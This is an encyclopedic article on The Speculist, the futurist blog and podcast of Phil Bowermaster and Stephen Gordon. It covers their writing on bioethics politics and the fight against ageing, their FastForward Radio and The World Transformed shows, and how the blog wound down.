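# The Speculist: the futurist blog of Phil Bowermaster and Stephen Gordon

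## What was The Speculist, and what did it publish?

The Speculist was a blog about the future and the technologies that might bring it about. Phil Bowermaster started it and wrote it with Stephen Gordon. The posts that other bloggers picked up dealt mostly with ageing, death and the politics of medical research. Bowermaster and Gordon also hosted an Internet radio show, FastForward Radio, under the Speculist name. Around the end of 2012, they moved the blog to another site and renamed it The World Transformed.

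No source gives the founding date, but the blog was running by February 2004. At the end of that month, a blogger who signs as Reason quoted one of Gordon's posts in *Bioethics Council* (2004), a roundup of bloggers' opinions, and introduced the authors as "our friends at the Speculist". The roundup appeared on Fight Aging!, Reason's blog, which campaigns for medical research into longer and healthier lives. Also in February, Reason announced there, in *"Death Sucks" Now a Longevity Meme Article* (2004), that an essay by Bowermaster had come out in revised form. The essay had first run as posts on both blogs, so The Speculist must be at least slightly older than the announcement.

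### Futurism on the early web

A group blog is a blog with more than one regular author. The phrase was in ordinary use by October 2005, when the Institute for the Future of the Book (2005) applied it to Crooked Timber, where the political scientist Henry Farrell was a contributor. Farrell had just argued in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that blogs let scholars talk across fields without the jargon and stiffness of journals, and sometimes brought them general readers. Outside the Beltway became a group blog almost by accident. According to its *OTB at 20*, five guest writers filled in while the owner was on vacation in November 2004, and they stayed on.

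The Speculist applied this format to futurism, writing about possible futures and the technologies that might bring them about. Much futurist writing of the period relied on the idea of a singularity, a supposed point at which technical change becomes too fast or too strange to predict, usually because something smarter than humans is driving it. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, traces the idea to a short 1993 essay by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge.

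In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge based part of his case on the experience of fellow novelists. "Hard" science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had once been able to set their wilder inventions millions of years ahead. By the time of the essay, Vinge wrote, their most careful extrapolations were running into a nearby "opaque wall across the future". Even an interplanetary civilisation now looked as if it would arrive only after human beings had ceased to be in charge. Vinge also rejected the idea that a machine of superhuman intelligence would be humanity's tool, since people are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

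That doctrine is awkward for a futurist, because if the wall is real, nobody can describe what lies behind it, and a blog can at most write about the approach. No source settles how Bowermaster and Gordon themselves defined the singularity. They were certainly interested in it, since Danaylov (2012), in *FastForward Radio by The Speculist Puts Socrates In The Spot*, describes an hour's interview with them about technology in general and the singularity in particular. But the short biography that accompanies Bowermaster's notice of the renaming offers leaders help in "managing accelerating change", and change that a leader can manage is much milder than the kind Vinge described. The biography is weak evidence for what Bowermaster believed in 2004, because it dates from the end of the blog's life and is partly an advertisement.

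Transhumanism is a separate idea, though the same people often held both. It is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. A 1990 definition extends this to the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. In *Want to Live Forever?*, a newspaper feature for the *Hartford Advocate*, Bulger (2008) described life extension, transhumanism and belief in the singularity as "loosely connected" movements. Someone can want another forty healthy years without expecting superhuman machines, or can expect such machines and dread them. Bowermaster's best-documented posts rely only on the idea that medicine might one day defeat ageing.

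In the same batch of posts as the roundup, Reason, writing at Fight Aging!, divided the life extension field into an old school and a new one. The old school dated from the 1970s and relied on supplements, vitamins and hormones, along with some interest in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival). The new school was less than ten years old and focused on stem cells, regenerative medicine and nanomedicine, though by Reason's own account its therapies did not yet exist. Bowermaster's writing on ageing shares the new school's outlook, as it concerns what will happen once a treatment works and has little to do with which pills to take in the meantime.

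Bowermaster and Gordon called people who thought this way "Speculists". In an undated discussion of "Speculist Essentials", listed on the successor site, they and a third host, Michael D., set out to trace the influences behind what they called their "unusual outlook on the future". Each host named a film or television show, a work of fiction, a nonfiction book, a website, an event and a person that had shaped them "as Speculists", and audience members did the same. Two of the six categories were for made-up stories, so the hosts plainly saw fiction as a source of their futurism.

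### Politics and critics

The Speculist's posts are short opinion essays, usually prompted by a news story or by something another blogger had written. This description draws on the long passages that other bloggers copied out. No source establishes the blog's tagline, the names of any recurring features or how often posts appeared in a given year.

In a typical post from February 2004, Gordon discussed President George W. Bush's recent replacement of two members of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the White House on questions such as stem cell research. Both had spoken in favor of therapeutic cloning, the creation of cloned embryos as a source of stem cells for treatment. One was Elizabeth Blackburn, an expert on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. A White House spokeswoman said the two members' terms had expired in January, but Gordon did not believe that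 was the reason. Gordon argued that a president who was still deciding would want to hear every viewpoint, so one who removed dissenters must have already decided and be looking for cover. Gordon imagined Bush telling Congress that the whole council supported a bill.

The federal government already restricted its funding for embryonic stem cell research, but some states were preparing to fund it themselves. Gordon predicted that Bush would use a second term, which he had not yet won, to outlaw the research nationally. He asked why else Bush would "care so much about the composition" of the council.

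An obvious answer to that question was that a president might want a friendly council merely to defend the funding limits already in place. Reason's own commentary described the council's job in much the same way, as justifying existing policy. Gordon's evidence fitted either motive, and he picked the more alarming one. Bush won the second term, but no national ban became law during it.

Not everyone on the futurist side thought the council was worth a fight, either. James Hughes, writing at the blog Cyborg Democracy, called it largely irrelevant after returning from a meeting on converging technologies where speaker after speaker had dismissed it. Reason disagreed, arguing that government policy had already set regenerative medicine back badly in the United States. A reader named Anne LeBlanc later disputed that premise in a comment at Fight Aging!. LeBlanc knew of no effort to block medical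 advances and pointed to vigorous work on adult stem cells. LeBlanc suggested that if anything was slowing the field, it was the diversion of money from that work to embryonic cells. Even people who wanted the cures thus disagreed about whether the council mattered and whether embryonic research was the thing to defend, and Gordon's post took one side on both questions.

Bowermaster also took on critics of futurism. Futurisms, the blog of the American technology and society journal *The New Atlantis*, specialised in criticism of transhumanist ideas. In the notice for the journal's *The Crisis of Everyday Life*, the blog's writer said that Bowermaster had "fired a volley across our bow" and complained that his post contained "a few misrepresentations". The notice is undated and gives no example of a misrepresentation, so readers cannot tell from it whether the complaint was fair.

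### The war against death

A friendlier argument with Reason shows much better how Bowermaster reasoned. Its background is the essay "Death Sucks", which began as posts on the two blogs. Reason published the revised version at the Longevity Meme, a companion site for introductory articles. In Fight Aging!'s *Death Still Sucks* (2004), Reason recommended it as an inspirational piece, "from the heart and with meaning", about what drives people to fight ageing. The recommendation didn't mention any particular therapy. Almost a year later, Reason was still sending readers to the essay for an overview of Bowermaster's views.

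By then Bowermaster had moved on to the harder question of why, if death from ageing is a catastrophe, so few people behave as if it were one. Another advocate, Jay Fox, had asked this in a piece called "Where's the Rage", and Reason (2005) reproduced much of Bowermaster's answer in *Phil Bowermaster on "Where's the Rage"*.

Bowermaster began by arguing that human beings have always been at war with death, and that this war produced science, medicine, religion and the rest of human culture. But the people fighting it were rational and knew their limits. Each of them was certain to die, even though the tribe could fight on forever, so it made sense to accept one's own death. Refusing to accept it would have been like refusing to accept gravity, and anyone who dwelt on it would have gone mad.

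This is a more generous account of public indifference than advocates usually give. Bowermaster thought people who shrug at ageing were following a rule that had served their ancestors well, rather than being stupid or cowardly. They would keep following it until they saw evidence that it was no longer true, and that evidence would have to be "some very youthful 80-120 year olds" who could speak from experience. He expected many people to die needlessly before such witnesses appeared. After that, he guessed, things would move very fast, and the rage that Fox was looking for would emerge and reshape the world.

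The forecast resembles the singularity in outline, since a long wait leads to a threshold and then to sudden change. But the change is in public opinion, and a few healthy old people trigger it rather than Vinge's superhuman machine. The forecast is usefully testable, at least in principle. Its weak point is the timing. A treatment that reversed the damage of ageing could produce a youthful 80-year-old within a few years, but one that only slowed the damage from middle age onwards would take decades to produce the first convincing example. Bowermaster does not distinguish the two cases in the passages that Reason quoted, though by his own reckoning a great many lives depend on the difference.

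Reason thought the forecast too gloomy and replied that the existence of an anti-ageing industry proved people were already looking ahead. Bowermaster answered in the comments on 28 January 2005 that such people were like the "very few" who would have taken the Montgolfier or Wright brothers seriously before they flew, and that attitudes changed after the flights.

Bowermaster had the stronger argument on this point. A person can buy a supplement hoping to feel younger at sixty and still take death at eighty-five for granted. Reason was also poorly placed to rely on the industry, having complained a year earlier that its bad science, quackery and fraud were damaging the reputation of legitimate research.

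Reason's next reply was stronger. Reason wrote that advocates should proceed as though they could bring the change forward, because so many lives were at stake and there was "no significant downside". This amounted to a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because the possible gain is enormous and the stake is small. Reason and Bowermaster could both be right, because Bowermaster was predicting when most people would change their minds, while Reason was discussing what the few who already had should do in the meantime.

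Their views do conflict over money. In 2004 Reason had written that the arrival of working therapies depended on advocacy, education, research funding and the will of society. If that is so, Bowermaster's forecast is circular, because the public will not care until it sees youthful centenarians, and there will be none until enough of the public cares to pay for the research. The comparison with flight is misleading here, because the Wright brothers could pay for their aeroplane out of a bicycle business, but a business that small could not fund clinical trials. Bowermaster's sequence works only if a minority is rich or stubborn enough to fund the first demonstration while everyone else stays unconvinced, which is close to what Reason was asking advocates to bring about.

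## How did Bowermaster and Gordon share the work, and what became of the blog?

Gordon was writing for The Speculist by the end of February 2004, when Reason quoted his post about the President's Council on Bioethics. No source records when or how he joined, or whether Bowermaster had written the blog alone before that. Most of the evidence about their partnership comes from the radio show, which is much better documented than the blog.

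### The writing

Other bloggers credited only a few Speculist posts to one man or the other. Gordon wrote the post on the council. Bowermaster wrote the posts behind "Death Sucks", the answer to Jay Fox and the post that annoyed The New Atlantis's blog Futurisms. These credits are too poor a sample to show that Gordon handled politics while Bowermaster handled death and the critics. The blog ran under its original name for almost nine years, if not longer, and Reason, who preserved most of the evidence, picked posts that suited a site about ageing. No source includes a statement from either man about how they divided the subjects, or credits a regular feature to either of them.

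The radio show gives more evidence of each man's tastes, but it is a poor guide to the writing. In January 2019 the hosts chose their favorite predictions for the year. According to the episode notes of The World Transformed, Bowermaster worked from two published lists that covered solar parks, electric vehicles, blockchain and commercial drones. Gordon's predictions were all about space. He expected SpaceX's Dragon 2 and Boeing's Starliner to make their first test flights that year, and then to carry people. Both capsules flew in 2019, but neither carried a crew until later. In August 2018, The World Transformed had devoted a whole episode to another of Gordon's ideas, a pipeline from the Missouri River to the headwaters of the Colorado to bring water to the dry American West.

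Gordon's best-documented post is about the politics of stem cells, although from these shows, one would expect him to be the blog's space and engineering writer.

### FastForward Radio

No source gives the date of the first FastForwardRadio show, but the podcast was running by December 2009, when the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, recommended it in *Merkle and Anissimov on FastForwardRadio*. The institute called it "The Speculist blog's FastForwardRadio podcast". Over several weeks, Bowermaster and Gordon interviewed people due to speak at the institute's conference on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, planned for January 2010 in Palo Alto. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and the futurist Michael Anissimov appeared together on one show. The institute's *Robin Hanson and Brian Wang Tonight on Fast Forward Radio* advertised another, with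 the economist Hanson and the futurist Wang. Both shows aired at 10 p.m. Eastern time.

"The World Transformed" was at first the name of a special series within FastForward Radio. The first, in 2009, was a basic introduction to the big changes the hosts expected. For the second, which began on 29 June 2011, Bowermaster promised 30 guests, alone or in panels. The hosts asked each guest why people should be concerned about a particular transformation, and what individuals and societies should do about it. Guests also had to pick the one change they would tell people to focus on, and say what people could gain by getting it right or lose by getting it wrong.

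These questions assume that people can still direct the future. A guest who agreed with Vinge that humans would soon no longer be in charge would have had trouble answering most of them.

### The change of name

The day after the final edition of FastForward Radio, Bowermaster announced that a new series called The World Transformed would start in "January 2012". The year must be a mistake for 2013. In the same notice he wrote that the site had been unused since the last special series, which began in June 2011, ended "well over a year ago". FastForward Radio was also still running on 5 December 2012, when Danaylov was a guest.

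The new name was in use by February 2013. That month, in *What Are You Scared Of?* (2013), Bowermaster introduced a show about the worries that the online magazine *Edge* had collected from scientists and other thinkers for 2013. So FastForward Radio ended in December 2012 or at the very start of January 2013.

Bowermaster explained the move by saying that the site was "too good a resource not to be used" and could house both the blog and the podcast. He described The World Transformed as the sequel to both. He also wrote that "all of our principal blogging operations" would move there, which leaves open whether anything still appeared at the old address.

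### Counting the shows

For the 100th show under the new name, Bowermaster wrote that he and Gordon had made more than 400 podcasts over the years. They were looking back on "the past two years", so the show dates from around the end of 2014, and they were making about one a week.

The notes for later episodes end in codes such as "WT 494-820". No source explains the codes, but most likely "WT" stands for The World Transformed, the first number is the episode's number in that series, and the second is its number among all the hosts' podcasts. If so, subtracting the first number from the second gives the number of episodes outside the series. The codes and dates below come from three directory listings for The World Transformed.

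| Show | Published | Code | Shows outside the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest summer movies | 27 July 2018 | WT 459-777 | 318 |
| Elon Musk's troubles | 13 October 2018 | WT 477-797 | 320 |
| Predictions 2019 | 11 January 2019 | WT 487-810 | 323 |
| Return to the Moon | 3 August 2019 | WT 491-816 | 325 |
| Replicator | 29 August 2019 | WT 494-820 | 326 |
| Terraforming Mars | 17 October 2019 | WT 495-822 | 327 |

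If this reading is right, the last column should rise by one each time the hosts release something in another series, and in 2019 it does. Between "WT 490-813" and "WT 491-816" they released two interviews for a business series called Fast Forward. One is coded "FF 010-814", and the other has no code but fits the gap at 815. A third Fast Forward interview, "FF 012-817", explains the rise from 325 to 326, and the first show of a series on smart cities, "SC 001-821", explains the rise to 327.

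By the Mars show, the hosts had made 495 episodes of The World Transformed, 12 of Fast Forward and one on smart cities. That leaves 314 of the 822 shows, presumably the whole run of FastForward Radio, including its special series.

The hosts' own counts are consistent with this. Adding 100 shows to 314 gives 414, which fits "more than 400", though any starting figure a little above 300 would fit too. A better check is their 800th podcast, which they celebrated in November 2018. That date fits the codes, which place number 797 in mid-October and number 810 in the following January.

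The directory Castbox counts 884 episodes of the podcast, 60 more than the highest code. Duplicates may explain some of the difference, since another directory lists the same show about UFOs twice on 24 August 2019, but no source explains all of it.

### The late programme

Most of the late shows were conversations between the two men, prompted by a few news links, as many of the blog posts had been. The show on terraforming Mars, or making it more like Earth, ran for just under 23 minutes. The hosts began with an article at the blog NextBigFuture on how bacteria, factories and giant mirrors in orbit could transform the planet in 50 years. They contrasted it with a piece by George Dvorsky at Gizmodo, who argued that humans would never colonise Mars, and added a report on Elon Musk's proposal to bomb the planet with nuclear weapons. They then asked whether terraforming would be right if Mars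 already had life, and whether people should change themselves to suit the planet instead.

The hosts kept returning to the subject of ageing. In August 2018 they challenged a *New York Times* opinion piece whose author held that mortality is "integral to our humanity". They conceded that limits may help define people, but thought the struggle to overcome them does too. Bowermaster had made a similar argument in 2005, when he traced human culture to a long war with death.

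In an undated notice, Bowermaster advertised a discussion of "crazy" ideas for life extension and asked whether immortality would need extreme interventions or something more modest. For another show, he asked whether common drugs already on sale might extend life significantly. He had once been waiting for a treatment that nobody yet had, so this was a change of emphasis.

The mood was cheerful, often on principle. For the 800th podcast the hosts argued for "Outrageous Optimism", including the hope that everyone might one day be rich. They also gave critics some time, and in July 2018 discussed "Survival of the Richest", an essay about billionaires preparing for the collapse of society, whose author asked whether transhumanists were any different.

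They were less careful with Jim Elvidge, who came on in January 2019 to argue across three shows that the universe is a digital simulation. By the third, he and the hosts were discussing reincarnation and parallel universes. The notes include a promise of "a lot more evidence than you might suspect" but no mention of anyone who disagrees, whereas for Mars the hosts had at least found an article on each side.

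Listeners seem to have liked the podcast's content more than its sound quality. One reviewer in Apple's directory, which also lists The World Transformed, thought most futurist podcasts were "pretty lame" and this one was first-rate, but begged for better sound. Another found the sound much improved and the 30-minute format perfect.

The hosts launched their business interviews with an undated invitation, The World Transformed's *Shaping the Future*, in which they wrote that the show now aired daily and drew up to 20,000 listens, downloads and views a month. They sought business and technology leaders to interview and, for the first time, offered guests' organisations the chance to sponsor the interviews. A sponsor would help shape the outline of the interview, could stop its release, and would own full distribution rights to the recording. The package also included an article and a short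 e-book. The publisher was to be Speculist Media, which kept the old name in use after the blog had dropped it.

A sponsored interview on those terms is close to advertising and is weak evidence of what Bowermaster or Gordon thought. In 2011 they had asked every guest their own questions, including the one about risks. No source identifies which later guests paid. But the notes for "Data Is Money", an October 2019 episode with the founder of the security firm ShieldIO and a vice president of Oracle, describe the problem of testing software on sensitive data, raise the prospect of solving it, and then direct listeners to a listing on Oracle's online marketplace.

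Bowermaster handled most of the programme's business coverage. Both men hosted a July 2018 interview about data modelling, but Bowermaster alone interviewed a consultant about smart cities. He and Ron Powell, an industry analyst who was the executive producer of the Fast Forward series, co-hosted an interview about robots that teach children to code.

### The end of the show and the blog

The hosts released twelve shows in August 2018 but only sixteen in all of 2019, with none between mid-February and late July. Six of that year's last eleven shows were business interviews. The Mars discussion of 17 October is the last listed episode whose notes name Gordon.

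After two more business interviews that month, the podcast released no episodes until 11 June 2020, when Powell interviewed Michal Klaus, the chief executive of the data company Ataccama, about what governments needed in order to reopen their economies after Covid-19. The episode's notes don't mention Bowermaster or Gordon, who had made the podcast for more than a decade. Castbox lists no later episode, though others may have come out elsewhere.

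The end of the written blog is harder to date, partly because the writing had merged with the show. Many posts on the new site announce in a sentence or two what "Phil and Stephen" will discuss. *What Are You Scared Of?* also introduces an episode, but it is a little more like a blog post, since Bowermaster joked about a zombie apocalypse and later added an update that pointed readers to the full *Edge* essays.

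The author box on that page credits "Phil" with 523 articles. Going by the codes, the hosts made 510 shows between the change of name and the end of October 2019. Because the figures are so close, most of the articles may well be show notices, one for each episode. This is only an inference, since the article count is undated and could include posts from the special series of 2009 and 2011. If it is right, The Speculist gradually changed from a blog of opinion essays into a list of show notices, with no clear date for the change, and the notices stopped when the show ended.

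No source gives the date of the last post, and none records either man explaining why he stopped.
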